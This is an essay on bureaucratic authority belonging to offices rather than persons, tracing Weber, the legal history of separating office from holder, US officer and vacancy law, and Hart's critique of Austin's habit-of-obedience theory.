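# Bureaucratic authority vested in offices rather than persons

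## What does it mean for authority to belong to an office?

In modern states and firms, most authority belongs to posts, and people exercise it only while they occupy them. For example, a clerk in a city's building department signs a permit on Monday that gives a builder the right to dig a foundation. The neighbours, the police and the courts all have to treat the permit as valid. The clerk retires that evening. If she signed an identical form on Tuesday, it would have no legal effect, while her successor, who had no power to approve permits the day before, can now issue them. Monday's permit remains valid even though the clerk who signed it no longer has any authority over building in the city.

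The clerk knows the building code as well as she did on Monday, and probably better than her successor does. Only her relation to a position defined by rules changed overnight, and this is what people mean by authority vested in an office.

### Power, domination and three kinds of authority

The German sociologist Max Weber (1864–1920) gave the standard account of such authority, mainly in *Economy and Society*, which his widow published after his death. In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, the older English version of part of that book, Weber (1922) began by defining power (*Macht*) as the probability that one actor in a social relationship can "carry out his own will despite resistance", whatever that probability rests on. He defined domination (*Herrschaft*) as the probability that a given group of people will obey a command with a given content. Translators have also rendered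 *Herrschaft* as "authority", "rulership" and "imperative control", and the German term does not imply cruelty as the English word "domination" can.

Power and domination are both probabilities, so both come in degrees. Andreas Anter, in *Power and Rulership in Max Weber*, treats this point as Weber's real innovation. Weber found the concept of power too shapeless to be of much use, because charm, money or skill in argument can all let someone prevail. Domination is a stricter concept. A large bank that can force smaller banks into a cartel has power over them, but on Weber's definition it does not yet dominate them. It would do so if its managers gave orders that the other banks carried out simply because they were orders, under supervision and whatever the content. The permit clerk exercises domination, because when she refuses a permit, the builder does not build, even if he thinks the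 refusal foolish.

Why do people obey? Weber listed habit, affection and calculation of advantage, and thought that even all of these together make an unreliable foundation. Every lasting system of domination therefore also tries to cultivate a belief that it is legitimate, and he sorted the systems by the kind of legitimacy they claim. Weber (2019), in *Typen der Herrschaft*, a reprint of an essay from 1922, picked out the purest case of each:

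- Legal authority (usually "legal-rational" in later writing) rests on a belief in properly enacted rules and in the right of people whom those rules put in charge to give orders. Its purest case is a bureaucracy, such as the building department.
- Traditional authority rests on a belief in the sanctity of arrangements that have always existed. Its purest case is the patriarch, whose household obeys him out of piety.
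- Charismatic authority rests on devotion to the extraordinary gifts of an individual, such as a prophet.

The prophet least resembles an official. He has no salary or defined sphere of competence, nobody appointed him, and he loses his authority if his followers come to think that his god has deserted him. The patriarch resembles an official more than he seems to, since he too holds a position that someone else held before him, but succession alone does not make authority bureaucratic. Members of his household believe they owe obedience to him personally, and he may follow his own preferences where tradition is silent. Under legal authority, people believe they owe obedience to the rules, and to an official only so far as the rules provide.

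Weber offered these as "ideal types", deliberately exaggerated models for comparing real cases. Sager and Rosser (2021), in *Weberian Bureaucracy*, complain that later writers have mistaken the bureaucratic model for a description of actual administrations or for a recommendation. Weber said explicitly that no system of rule is bureaucratic at every level. The person at the top is a monarch, an elected president or a party leader, who does not gain the position through a qualifying examination.

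The legal type of authority is unusual because it binds the superior as well. In the 1922 essay, Weber observed that whoever gives an order is also obeying a rule in giving it. Weber's *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* extends the point to an elected head of state and adds that the duty to obey stops where the official's assigned sphere stops. The head of the building department can tell the clerk to check flood maps before she signs. If he tells her to refuse every application from his brother-in-law's competitors, he is outside his sphere, and she has no duty to obey.

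### How an office detaches power from a person

Each feature of the modern office that Weber lists, however routine it seems, removes one way for power to become attached to an individual.

Under fixed competence, rules set out in advance what the holder of a post may decide and what means of compulsion she may use, so her authority is the same whether she is timid or brilliant. Weber (1978), in *Economy and Society*, contrasted this with older empires, whose rulers acted through table companions and court servants on commissions created for the occasion. Such a man's power could extend as far as the ruler trusted him.

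Hierarchy puts each office under the supervision of a higher one and gives citizens a route of appeal. Someone who has never met a clerk can overturn her decision by looking at the case and the rules, but the superior may not simply take over her work. The 1978 translation says that a new incumbent will "always" follow when a vacancy occurs. Another translation, Weber's *Bureaucracy*, says only that an office "tends" to continue under another holder, which is easier to believe because governments do abolish posts.

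Written files let an official's successor take over a half-finished case. Officials record the proposals that led to a decision as well as the decision itself, so the knowledge stays in the office's files when they leave. Weber thought this continuity also depended on habit. He called the anarchist hope of ending domination by burning public records naive, because officials and citizens would go on following the rules they were used to.

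Appointment by qualification makes officeholders interchangeable. A superior chooses a clerk because she has passed an examination or earned a diploma, and anyone else with the same qualification could have had the job. An elected official, by contrast, has his own backers among the voters or party bosses, and their support lets him stand up to his superiors. This is why Weber did not count him as purely bureaucratic.

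The clerk earns a fixed salary based on her rank and later receives a pension. If she lived off the permit fees instead, she would have a private stake in every decision she made.

Finally, she owns neither the post nor anything that goes with it. The city's funds, stamps and premises are separate from her own property, and she cannot sell the job, lease it or leave it to her daughter. In the Middle Ages, and often much later, holders treated offices as sources of income to exploit. Weber argued that a judge's protection against dismissal serves impartial judging and gives the judge no property in the post, though such security can look like a survival of the older practice. A passage reprinted in *Max Weber on Bureaucracy* describes how officials strive for a "right to the office", with regular disciplinary procedures in place of a superior's discretion. Part of the resistance to separating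 power from persons therefore comes from the staff, and the separation is never quite complete.

Weber's favourite illustration of the result was Otto von Bismarck, the German chancellor, who over many years had removed every independent statesman from his ministry and made the remaining ministers depend on him. When Bismarck resigned, he was surprised to find that they went on running their ministries undisturbed, as though one part of a machine had been swapped for another. Weber also remarked that an occupying army need only change the top officials for the rest to go on working. He gave no documents for either anecdote. The Bismarck story is decent evidence that the ministries did not need personal loyalty to the chancellor to keep running, but it doesn't show how much the ministers' decisions changed after he left.

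### The office, its holder, the official act and the organisation

In everyday English, "office" can mean a room, a job or a whole agency, and Weber used the word loosely too. The permit case involves four distinct things. The office is the position of permit clerk, with its duties and powers. The officeholder is the woman who filled it until Monday evening, and then her successor. The official act is the signing of a permit, on the right form and within the clerk's competence. The organisation is the city administration, which contains this office and many others, and in whose name the clerk issues the permit.

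The same person at the same desk can perform both official and private acts. Weber's example was the Catholic doctrine of papal infallibility, which covers the pope only when he speaks *ex cathedra*, in the exercise of his office. If the clerk writes to her neighbour during working hours to complain about his hedge, the letter is private, and using city letterhead would not make it an order.

### Legal power and getting one's way

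"The power of the office" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. One is legal power, the ability to change people's rights and duties by an act that the rules recognise, as the clerk does when she signs. The other is the practical ability to bring about what one wants. Weber defines power in the practical sense, as the probability that someone will prevail, and a person with every legal power can still fail.

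Nobody disputed Frederick the Great's right to legislate in Prussia, but Weber recounts in *Bureaucracy* that his officials ignored his repeated decrees on the abolition of serfdom, treating them as the passing ideas of an amateur. The Russian tsars, by Weber's account, seldom achieved anything lasting that displeased their own bureaucracy. He expected the same in parliamentary states, where the trained permanent official is likelier to get his way in the long run than the cabinet minister above him. The minister has the legal power but depends on the official for advice on how to use it, because the official knows the subject, controls the files, and can keep much of their contents secret.

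Weber accepted that officials can lose a conflict with their ruler. A monarch with many ambitious candidates for office can replace a troublesome official, and only officials with private means can comfortably risk dismissal. He also argued that being indispensable does not by itself give people power, since slaves were at least as indispensable to slave economies as officials are to modern states.

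Someone can have one of the two abilities without the other in everyday cases as well. A clerk who dislikes an applicant may leave his file at the bottom of the pile for months, although no rule gives her the power to delay him. After she retires, she may still decide who builds in the city, without any legal power, if her successor telephones her every week to ask what to do. Legal power plainly passes with the post, but it is much less clear whether practical ability does, and an argument that legal power passes is not enough to show it.

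### Whose power is it?

Weber defines power as the chance of carrying out one's *own will*. An office has no will, so it is hard to see how it could hold power. Sager and Rosser find the older English translation inaccurate, but the newer one that Anter quotes has "one's own will", which matches *den eignen Willen* in the German of Weber's *Wirtschaft und Gesellschaft* (1921). Anter calls the definition personalistic, intentional and voluntaristic, meaning that it requires a person who wants something and tries to get it. He adds that for Weber power arises in action and cannot be owned, which makes it even harder to see how an office could hold it.

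The will in question does not seem to be the clerk's. Weber's ideal official works *sine ira et studio*, without hatred or passion, and keeps personal motives out of the decision. Suppose the clerk loves the design of a house but refuses the permit because the plot is too small under the code. She prevails against the builder's resistance, but it is odd to say that *her* will has prevailed, since the better she does her job, the less her will affects the result.

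Weber's definition of domination seems to leave more room for an office to be the source of a command, because it mentions a command and people who obey it but not anyone's will. He also wrote, however, that domination requires the actual presence of a person who successfully issues orders to others, which partly rules out this reading too. The requirement fits his general method, which explains social life through the meaning that individuals attach to their actions. Elsewhere he was less strict, and wrote of bureaucracy's own interest in power and even of its "power instinct". His text can therefore support more than one answer to what holds power, as opposed to what serves as a means of exercising it.

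There are three possible views of what it means for an office to have power. On the first, reduction to the holder, the office's power is just the power of whoever now occupies it. If a clerk has the power on Monday and her successor has it on Tuesday, "the office" is shorthand for the two of them in turn. On the second, reduction to the many, the power consists in the attitudes and actions of everyone who treats the clerk's signature as binding, including the builder, the neighbours, the police and the judge. The third view takes the ordinary way of speaking literally. The office itself has the power, and neither the holder nor the people who recognise the office account for all of it.

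If the power belongs to the clerk, replacing the clerk with an AI system would give the system that power. If it belongs to the office, or to the people who recognise the office, the system might be only a means of exercising it, and anyone who wanted to check that power would have to look beyond the system.

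## How did law separate the office from the person who holds it?

Lawyers and churchmen developed the arrangement that passes the permit clerk's powers to her successor. They did so over more than two thousand years and without an overall plan, usually while trying to settle a narrower question, such as whether a sinful priest could baptise or who owned a field after the parson died.

Daniel Carpenter, in *Toward a Theory of Office*, complains that his fellow political scientists have largely ignored this history and have not convincingly explained why offices exist or why laws delegate power to them and not to persons. Government by office, he writes, "places power in common nouns as opposed to proper nouns". Herbert Simon, a founder of the modern theory of organisations, had asked a similar question: if an organisation needs only the right man, why create a position for him when he could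 make one to suit his own abilities? Carpenter replies that an office is more than a position. The Latin *officium* implied obligations, and people can still tell from an office whose job it is to deal with their problem and whom to blame when nobody does. He finds a loose doctrine, running from Cicero through the medieval bishops to George Washington, that nobody may own an office, seize it, or run it for a faction or for profit. Carpenter doubts that the doctrine is coherent, and his lecture proposes a research programme more than an explanation. The history suggests that people separated power from persons piecemeal, when leaving the two together had caused a particular problem.

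### Magistrates who had to give accounts

Officials in classical Athens lost their powers on a fixed date and then had to answer for how they had used them. Auditors examined their accounts in public, and citizens could bring complaints about their conduct. Greek writers contrasted this accountable office with kingship, since nobody could audit a king. An audit requires people to distinguish what a man did with the city's money and powers from what he did with his own, but they can do this without thinking of the office as something that exists apart from him.

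The Romans did not fully separate the office from its holder, and used one word, *magistratus*, for both. Each year the praetor, the magistrate in charge of the courts, published an edict announcing how he would handle cases, written in the first person with phrases such as "I will order" and "I will force". The edict lapsed with his year in office, although by custom the next praetor copied most of it. But when Cicero prosecuted the corrupt governor Gaius Verres in 70 BC, he also accused him of having sold his decisions during his earlier year as praetor, a charge that assumed the decisions did not belong to Verres personally.

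Roman jurists also discussed the case of Barbarius Philippus, a runaway slave who became praetor although no slave could lawfully hold the post. Ulpian, writing in the early third century, thought it more humane to let all of Barbarius's judgments stand than to void them, for the sake of the people who had brought their cases to him. Modern courts still reason in much the same way.

### Wicked priests and bought bishoprics

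During the persecution of Christians at the start of the fourth century, some clergy handed over their scriptures to the Roman authorities. A party in North Africa, known as the Donatists after their bishop Donatus, held that these men could no longer give valid sacraments or ordain priests. On this view, no believer could be sure his own baptism was valid, because it depended on what the man who performed it, and the man who had ordained him, might have done in secret. A church council at Arles ruled against the Donatists in 314. Augustine of Hippo later supplied the main argument against them, that the sacrament belongs to Christ and the priest only administers it, so Christ is the one who baptises even when Judas performs the rite. The Church came to teach that a sacrament is valid whatever the priest's character, provided he performs the rite properly and intends what the Church intends.

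Weber called the belief behind such doctrines the "charisma of office". Barisione, in *Reviving meta-personal charisma in Max Weber*, quotes his description of it as a belief in "the specific state of grace of a social institution as such". A prophet's gift is likely to die with him, so his disciples, who often live off the movement, have good reason to attach it to something more durable, such as a family line or a post that new people can enter through a ceremony. Barisione argues that most later writers noticed only personal charisma, while Weber also found charisma in positions and rituals. Weber held that a constitutional monarch with hardly any real power still makes the social order legitimate "by his mere existence".

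michaelgheller, in *Depersonalized Charisma in Institutional History*, reproduces a passage by the sociologist Reinhard Bendix, who considered Catholic doctrine the most complete separation of an office's charisma from the worth of its holder. Bendix explained that the Church could free itself from the accidents of individual lives only if nobody questioned a cleric's qualification, "however depraved the priest himself might be". The change rarely goes smoothly, and Weber thought that conflict between the charisma of an office and personal charisma was typical of many periods.

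Unlike the clerk, a priest keeps some of his power when he loses his post. Ordination marks him for life, so even after his bishop dismisses him he can validly consecrate bread and wine, although doing so breaks church law. The ruling against the Donatists thus separated the power from the man's character but not from the man. Canon lawyers had to distinguish this power of orders from jurisdiction, the power to govern a parish or diocese. A priest loses jurisdiction with his post, just as the clerk loses authority over permits.

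After the western Roman Empire fell, bishops had wide jurisdiction and did much of the administrative work of the new kingdoms, and kings and lords treated bishoprics as property to hand out or sell. Pope Gregory I wrote in 599 that a man who buys the priesthood wants the title and not the office. Ivo, bishop of Chartres and the most influential canon lawyer of his day, applied the same thinking to himself. King Philip I of France imprisoned him in 1092 after he refused to attend the king's irregular second marriage. When Ivo's supporters planned to free him by force, he forbade it, writing that he had become bishop without arms and that using them to recover the post would be the act of an invader.

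Ivo therefore held that a man's sins did not remove him from office, but that if he had obtained it corruptly, he might never have held it. This left open whether the ordinations he had performed were valid. Peter Damian, an eleventh-century cardinal, extended Augustine's reasoning to the priests ordained this way and accepted their orders as valid, while his fellow cardinal Humbert rejected them.

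### The parson's field

An office that outlasts its holders also needs an owner for its property between one holder and the next. This was not a problem in a monastery, because the monks remained when the abbot died. But an English parish had only one priest, the parson, and a plot of land called the glebe that helped to support him. Maitland (1900), in *The Corporation Sole*, describes how lawyers failed for centuries to agree on who owned the glebe.

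In the early twelfth century the local patron could still look much like the owner of the church and its land. Church law gradually reduced his rights to choosing the parson, but did not clearly make anyone else the owner. The parson could do more with the land than an ordinary tenant for life, but less than a full owner. In a 1430 case, Chief Justice Babington said that when an abbot died, the abbey's land stayed with the house, because the house could never be empty. He would not say the same of a parish church that had no parson, and instead placed the right in the patron, who could make no use of it. Thomas Littleton, whose fifteenth-century treatise on land law became a classic, decided that full ownership belonged to nobody. Others had described it as being in the clouds; Littleton said it was in abeyance, existing only in the contemplation of the law.

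In the sixteenth century lawyers began to call the parson a "corporation". Sir Edward Coke, a legal writer of the next generation, then divided corporations into "aggregate" ones, made up of many people, and "sole" ones, consisting of one officeholder and his successors. Maitland shows that the corporation sole never became a legal person that could own the parson's land while parsons came and went. Coke's corporation sole was still a mortal man, and when he died the land went back into abeyance. A parson also could not lease land to himself as a corporation, because the lawyers saw only one person there. By contrast, when eight men transferred a coal mine to a company of which they were the only members, an English court treated it as a sale by eight persons to a ninth.

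Maitland called the corporation sole "either natural man or juristic abortion". He had a reason to attack the idea, since he sympathised with the theory that organised groups are real persons, and a one-man corporation made all corporate personality look like make-believe. His evidence about the land is still hard to dispute, because Coke himself wrote that the land fell into abeyance. Legislators have kept using the corporation sole because it is convenient. England's Public Trustee is one, and so are some Catholic bishops in the United States.

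### The king who never died

The most famous attempt to separate an office from its holder concerned the English Crown. *The King's Two Bodies* (Kantorowicz, 1957) starts with a dispute over land in the duchy of Lancaster that Edward VI had leased while still a minor. An ordinary landowner under twenty-one could have escaped such a lease. The Crown's lawyers, whose discussion Kantorowicz dates to 1561 or 1562, agreed that the king could not, because he has two bodies. His natural body can be young, fall ill and die. His "body politic", which consists of policy and government, is invisible and intangible and has neither infancy nor old age. Edmund Plowden printed the argument in his law reports of 1571. Under the same theory, a king's death is only a "demise", in which the body politic passes from one natural body to another.

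Although the doctrine of the king's two bodies is the best-known legal separation of office from person, the lawyers won this case by arguing that the two bodies were indivisible. The Lancastrian kings had held the duchy as private property, apart from the lands of the Crown. A clean separation between king and man would therefore have made the lease the man's act and left it open to challenge. The lawyers argued that the greater body cured the defects of the lesser, even for land that the king held in his natural body.

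*The king's two bodies and the Crown a corporation sole* (2021) stresses that the two-bodies doctrine was Elizabethan, not medieval. It gradually displaced an older idea of the Crown as a corporation of many people, and lawyers came to confuse the king's body politic with the office of king. In *The Crown as Corporation*, Maitland (1901) called Plowden's reports a display of "metaphysiological" nonsense. His best argument is that if the king's political body never died, the powers he had delegated to judges and officers should have survived him, yet they lapsed. Lawsuits stopped and had to begin again, until Parliament removed such consequences one at a time. At the start of Queen Victoria's reign, the army still had to renew every officer's commission.

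The legal doctrine that the king never dies sometimes caused practical problems. Tenants of the barony of Langley, which the Crown had taken from a traitor, customarily paid a fine whenever their lord died. Once their lord was the king in his political capacity, they might never have to pay again. In 1738 Parliament decided that, for this purpose, the king's death should be treated like a private person's. Maitland's examples suggest that Parliament's routine legal fixes did more than the theory of the king's two bodies to make the powers of government independent of one man's life.

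### Offices for sale and offices on loan

Many lower officials owned their posts. The French crown sold offices in the sixteenth century to raise money, and from 1604 their holders could pay an annual tax for the right to pass them on. The jurist Jean Bodin (1530–1596) opposed treating offices as property and described an office as "a thing borrowed". He had in mind the Roman contract of *commodatum*, a free loan in which the borrower may use a thing but must return the same thing, and he saw the sovereign as the lender. George Washington used similar language when he gave up command of the Continental Army in 1783, writing that he had surrendered his public trust to those who had committed it to him.

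Practice took much longer to change. France's revolutionary assembly voted to abolish the sale of offices in 1789. Britain's Parliament restricted it in 1809, but army officers went on buying their commissions until 1871. Reformers also had to replace fees with salaries. Officials of the British Exchequer lived partly on fees until 1848. In the United States, federal prosecutors earned fees for their prosecutions until Congress put them on salaries in 1896. The legal historian Nicholas Parrillo found that prosecutions then fell, which shows that separating an office from its holder's income changed how people used its powers, not only how lawyers described them.

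### How American law draws the line

When the first American Congress set up the War Department in 1789, it began by naming the department's officers. Carpenter takes this as a sign that American statutes delegate power to offices more than to agencies. Because the Constitution prescribes how the government appoints its "officers", courts have had to decide which posts count as offices.

Chief Justice John Marshall drew an early distinction between an office and a contract with one individual in *United States v. Maurice* (1823). He looked for a continuing duty defined by the government's rules, and asked whether "those duties continue, though the person be changed". In *United States v. Germaine* (1879), the Supreme Court held that a surgeon who examined pension applicants when the government asked him to was not an officer, because the work was occasional. *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) added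 that an officer must exercise significant authority under federal law. The present test therefore requires a continuing position with delegated public authority. In *Lucia v. SEC* (2018), the Court found that the in-house judges of the Securities and Exchange Commission met this test because they held permanent posts and ran hearings with nearly all the powers of a trial judge. A consultant hired to write one report on a city's building code would not meet it, however much the city relied on her advice.

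The distinction also decides who pays when an official does wrong. *Kentucky v. Graham* (1985) arose from a police raid on a house during a search for a murder suspect. Several people who said the police had beaten them sued the head of the state police, among others. They settled for $60,000 and then asked the state of Kentucky to pay their lawyers. The Supreme Court refused because they had pursued the damages claim against the officials personally. The Court explained that a suit against an official in his personal capacity seeks his own money, and if he dies it continues against his estate. A suit against him in his official capacity is really a suit against the government body he serves, which has to pay any damages the law allows.

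The Court held in *Hafer v. Melo* (1991) that officials can be sued personally for official acts. Barbara Hafer, the newly elected auditor general of Pennsylvania, had dismissed employees, which only someone in her position could do. They could still sue her personally because "capacity" refers to how the plaintiff sues, not to how the defendant acted. If the permit clerk refuses a permit because of the applicant's religion, she uses the city's power but may still owe the damages herself. In an official-capacity suit, the court treats the city as the defendant, and any damages come from the city because her office has no money of its own.

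Officials often leave office while a case is pending. Under Rule 25(d) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, the successor automatically becomes the defendant in an official-capacity suit, even if the court never orders the substitution. A wrong name on later papers does not matter unless it affects someone's substantial rights. Substitution has been automatic only since 1961. In *Snyder v. Buck* (1950), a claim against the Navy's paymaster general for a death benefit failed because he had retired and nobody had substituted his successor within six months. Like the English statutes on the king's death, the 1961 change fixed a system in which a duty of the office could still lapse when its holder died or left.

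Under the de facto officer doctrine, courts uphold the acts of someone who appeared to hold an office lawfully, even if a flaw in the appointment later comes to light. For example, a couple stays married even if the registrar who married them was improperly appointed. As with Ulpian's slave praetor, the reason is to protect people who relied on the official and could not have been expected to check whether he was validly appointed. Someone who challenges the appointment in time may win a new hearing. In *Ryder v. United States* (1995), the Supreme Court gave one to a member of the Coast Guard who had challenged the appointment of his appeal judges while his case was still before them. Raymond Lucia also won a new hearing, before a different judge.

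The doctrine has another limit. Courts will often excuse a defect in a person's claim to an office, but in *Norton v. Shelby County* (1886) the Supreme Court would not excuse the lack of a lawful office. A board of commissioners in Tennessee had issued bonds to pay for railway shares, and the state's highest court had found that the law creating the board was unconstitutional. The Supreme Court held that the bonds were void because there was no lawful office for the commissioners to hold, even by mistake.

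### When nobody holds the post

Suppose the city takes three weeks to replace the retired clerk. Its rules still give the permit clerk the power to issue permits, so the power has not lapsed or gone back to the council, but there is no clerk to sign. An office can keep its powers while it is empty, even though nobody can use them.

Governments make rules about who may temporarily fill a vacant office. The War Department statute of 1789 gave the chief clerk custody of the department's records during a vacancy, without making him secretary. The main American statute today is the Federal Vacancies Reform Act of 1998, which covers most senior executive posts that need Senate approval. When such an official dies or resigns, the "first assistant" to the post normally becomes the acting official. The president may instead choose someone whom the Senate has confirmed for another post, or a sufficiently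 senior employee of the same agency. An acting official can usually serve for 210 days, with more time at the start of a new administration or while a nomination is before the Senate.

After that, the post must remain vacant, and only the head of the agency may perform the duties that the law reserves exclusively to that post. If anyone else performs them, the act has no legal force, and a later officeholder cannot ratify it. If the vacant post is that of the agency head, its exclusive powers still exist in law, but nobody can use them until someone lawfully fills the post.

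How much an agency can do without a lawful head depends on how many of the head's duties are exclusive, meaning that no one else may perform them. In 2020 a federal judge in Washington found that Ken Cuccinelli had not lawfully become acting head of the US immigration service, and set aside directives that cut the time asylum seekers had to prepare for an initial interview. Two years later, in *Arthrex v. Smith & Nephew*, a federal appeals court upheld a decision that the commissioner for patents had made while the post of Patent Office director was vacant. An earlier director had delegated the task, and the court read the Vacancies Act as covering only duties that an official cannot delegate. On that reading, much of an agency's work can continue for months without a head. Medieval judges lost their commissions when the king died, but a modern delegation can remain in force after the official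 who made it has left, because courts treat it as an act of the office. This is why a vacancy at the top often makes so little difference to the public.

A board with too few members can lose the use of its powers, even if the remaining members keep working. The National Labor Relations Board, which has five seats, shrank to two members at the start of 2008. Over the next 27 months, those two decided nearly 600 cases. In *New Process Steel v. NLRB* (2010), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that they had lacked the authority, because the statute allowed the board to delegate its powers only to a group of at least three members. The board itself still had its powers and could return to the cases once it had enough members.

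It remains unclear what it means for an empty office to "have" a power. One can say that the permit clerk's office has the power even while nobody is there to use it, or that nobody has it and the city's rules only provide that the next clerk will. The same permits are valid under either description, and Littleton left the ownership of the parson's field in roughly the same position. The second description suits people who think an office's power is only ever its holder's, but they still have to explain a rule that no holder made. This difficulty is close to the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's argument from succession.

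## Is the power of an office just the power of whoever holds it?

Someone who thinks an office's power is only its holder's can point out that nobody has ever seen an office act. Every permit the city has issued came from a clerk who read an application and signed a form. No permits are issued while the post is vacant, whatever powers the rules assign to it. An office also lacks a will, which Weber's definition of power requires. On this view, "the permit clerk" is just a description that fits a person, and "The president can veto this bill" means that a particular person, who happens to fit the description "the president", can veto it.

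The view is simple because it requires nothing beyond the people, papers and buildings that everyone already believes in. It also makes it harder for an official to escape blame by saying the office made the decision. It can allow for changes in who holds the office, since one description can fit different people at different times.

But "the permit clerk" works differently from "the tallest woman in the room". The tallest woman can reach the top shelf because of her own height. If she leaves, the description passes to the next tallest, who can reach no higher than before. When the clerk retires, the description "permit clerk" passes to her successor, who gains a new ability without any change in body, knowledge or character. A defender of the holder view has to explain where this ability comes from.

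### The death of Rex

One explanation is that people have come to obey her. The English jurist John Austin, in *The province of jurisprudence determined* (1832), built a theory of law on this kind of obedience. He held that laws are general commands, and a command is a wish backed by the power and intention to harm anyone who ignores it. A country's laws come from its sovereign, the person or body that most people habitually obey and that does not habitually obey anyone else. If the sovereign is one man, his authority consists in how other people behave towards him.

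H. L. A. Hart (1907–1992) attacked this theory in *Sovereign and Subject*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). In an earlier chapter, *Laws, Commands, and Orders*, he explained that he was criticizing a type of theory, not Austin's exact words, and would fill in Austin's gaps to make the theory as strong as possible. An argument that refutes Hart's version may therefore not apply to what Austin wrote.

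Hart imagines an absolute monarch, Rex, who has reigned so long that his subjects generally obey him. Each subject has a habit of obeying Rex personally. The population has this habit only in the sense that many people each have it, just as many people might have a habit of going to the tavern on Saturday nights. Nobody needs to have a view on whether Rex deserves to be obeyed.

Rex then dies, and his son Rex II gives his first order. Nobody has a habit of obeying Rex II, because he has never ordered anything. On the habit theory, his orders would not be law unless and until his subjects formed a habit of obeying him, and in the meantime nobody could make law. Legal systems seldom work like this. Where the eldest son succeeds, his first order is law as soon as he gives it. The order could still be law even if Rex II died straight afterwards, before any habit of obeying him had formed.

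Hart argued that the habit of obeying Rex I does not give his son any right to make law, or even make it likely that people will obey the son. Both problems disappear if, while Rex I was alive, people accepted a rule that lawmaking belongs to the eldest living descendant of a certain ancestor. Rex I was then just the person who qualified at the time, and the same rule covered his son before the son had done anything.

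Accepting a rule involves more than sharing a habit. Chess players all move the queen in the same way, but they also treat this as a standard. They criticise a player who moves it differently, and both they and that player regard the criticism as justified. Hart called this attitude the internal aspect of rules and stressed that it need not involve any feeling of compulsion.

The other half of Hart's argument concerns old laws. In 1944 an English court convicted a woman under the Witchcraft Act of 1735. By then nobody, English or French, could be in the habit of obeying George II, who had died in 1760. The Act was law in England and not in France because English courts accepted a rule that covered past lawmakers as well as present ones. Hart compared this to a tournament in which an umpire's decision in the first round still counts after another umpire has taken over.

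The same two points apply when the permit clerk retires. Her successor's first permit is valid before any builder has got used to dealing with the new clerk, and the permit the retired clerk signed on Monday stays valid.

The habit theory also has a problem within a single reign. Hart pointed out that Rex's subjects may need rules about the style in which he makes law, to distinguish his laws from private orders to his wife or mistress. If the power of the office were simply Rex's power, there would be no difference between the laws and the private orders. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz objected that Austin's theory counts every command of the sovereign as law, including commands that bypass the accepted procedure for making law.

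### Replies on Austin's behalf

Austin's defenders could say that people had a habit of obeying the king, whoever he was, so the habit carries over to Rex II when he takes the crown. Pomona College's *Austin on sovereignty*, a set of class notes, records this suggestion from two students and responds with a case in which Rex II's brother Bruce also claims to be king. A habit of obeying "the king" does not settle which brother to obey, so people need a rule that does.

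Austin himself came close to this position. He wrote that George was king of Britain because he fitted "the generic description of king", not because he was the individual George. He explained the maxim that the king never dies by noting that the office passes at once to the heir described in the Act of Settlement, the 1701 statute governing the succession. By contrast, he imagined Oliver Cromwell ruling England with an elected House of Commons. The members would have held their share of power as representatives, while Cromwell would have held his as the individual Cromwell.

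This makes Austin a better observer of offices than Hart's Rex suggests, but it creates a circularity in his theory. The Act of Settlement is law only if the sovereign commands it, and people need the Act to find out who the sovereign is. Austin could have avoided the circularity by answering that general opinion also supports the rule of succession, which would make the rule part of what he called positive morality. But a shared opinion about who is entitled to rule would then replace habit in his theory, and Austin denied that rules of opinion were laws in the proper sense. Eleftheriadis, in *Austin and the Electors* (2011), concludes that Austin explained the sovereignty of a body such as Parliament differently from that of a lone ruler, and that his explanation for such bodies conflicts with his account of law.

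A more promising reply is that habits can be general. A driver who has stopped at a thousand red lights will stop at one he has never seen before. Similarly, after ten peaceful successions, people may obey each new eldest son, and it would be easy to predict that they will obey Rex II. Hart's point about prediction therefore holds for the first king of a line but is much weaker for an old dynasty. A general habit still does not explain why people would say that Bruce's supporters had done something wrong rather than just broken a pattern. It also counts against the holder view, because a habit of obeying whoever is the eldest son is not a relation to any particular man.

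Thomas Hobbes had offered another solution in *Of the Several Kinds of Commonwealth by Institution*, a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651). Since kings and even whole assemblies die, he wrote, a state needs an "artificial eternity of life", which people call the right of succession. When a monarch dies, his subjects have no sovereign, and without one they cannot act together even to elect a new king. The reigning monarch must therefore choose his successor. If he says nothing, custom counts as a sign of his wishes, because he could have overruled it with a word. If there is no custom either, his children come first, since people usually favour their own. On this account, subjects who obey the new king are still obeying the old one.

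Rex I is dead by the time his choice of successor matters, so the people who carry it out must already treat a dead king's word as binding, which the habit theory could not explain. When Cromwell died in 1658, his council announced that he had named his son Richard to succeed him, and Richard was out of power within nine months. As a precaution, most of the early Capetian kings of France had a son crowned during their own lifetime. The habit theory can make sense of that, because it gave people time to get used to the son while his father was still there to enforce obedience.

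Hobbes, and later Austin, argued that old laws are law now by the authority of the present sovereign, who could repeal them and chooses not to. Hart replied that courts apply an unrepealed Victorian statute and ignore one that Parliament repealed under Edward VII, although the present sovereign has said nothing about either. To tell them apart, courts need a rule that gives effect to past enactments and past repeals.

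A defender could improve on Hobbes here. Suppose Rex II announces on his first day that all his father's laws will stand until he changes them. The old laws would then rest on a living king's command, and the courts would have a general instruction to follow. This is a reasonable answer to the puzzle about old laws, but it works only if Rex II already has the authority to make the announcement. The puzzle about his first order therefore remains, and it is the stronger half of Hart's case.

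Personal authority can exist without a rule of succession, and Austin thought imperial Rome was an example. By his account, no emperor took power under a fixed title, by descent, will or election. People obeyed an emperor while the army did. His death often dissolved the government until one general had beaten the others, and any rebel who overthrew him had as good a title as he had. Austin exaggerated, since several emperors handed power to a son or an adopted heir without a war, and Hobbes cited the first emperors as rulers who had declared their heirs. Even so, the civil wars over the succession look much like Hart's gap between the two kings. The holder view describes a successful general fairly well, but it does much worse with a permit clerk, whose retirement may go unnoticed outside the building department.

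### An office as a function

The Czech logician Pavel Tichý (1936–1994) proposed that a phrase like "the permit clerk" stands for what he called an individual office, rather than for the woman at the desk. Číhalová and Rybaříková explain in *A Comparison of Tichý’s and Prior’s Approach to Definite Descriptions* that an individual office is a function in the mathematical sense, a rule that takes a possible situation and a time and gives at most one person. If the retiring clerk is Ruth and her successor is Dana, the function gives Ruth for Monday and Dana for Tuesday in the actual situation. If the city had left the post empty for three weeks, the function would have given nobody for those weeks, but it would still have been the same kind of function.

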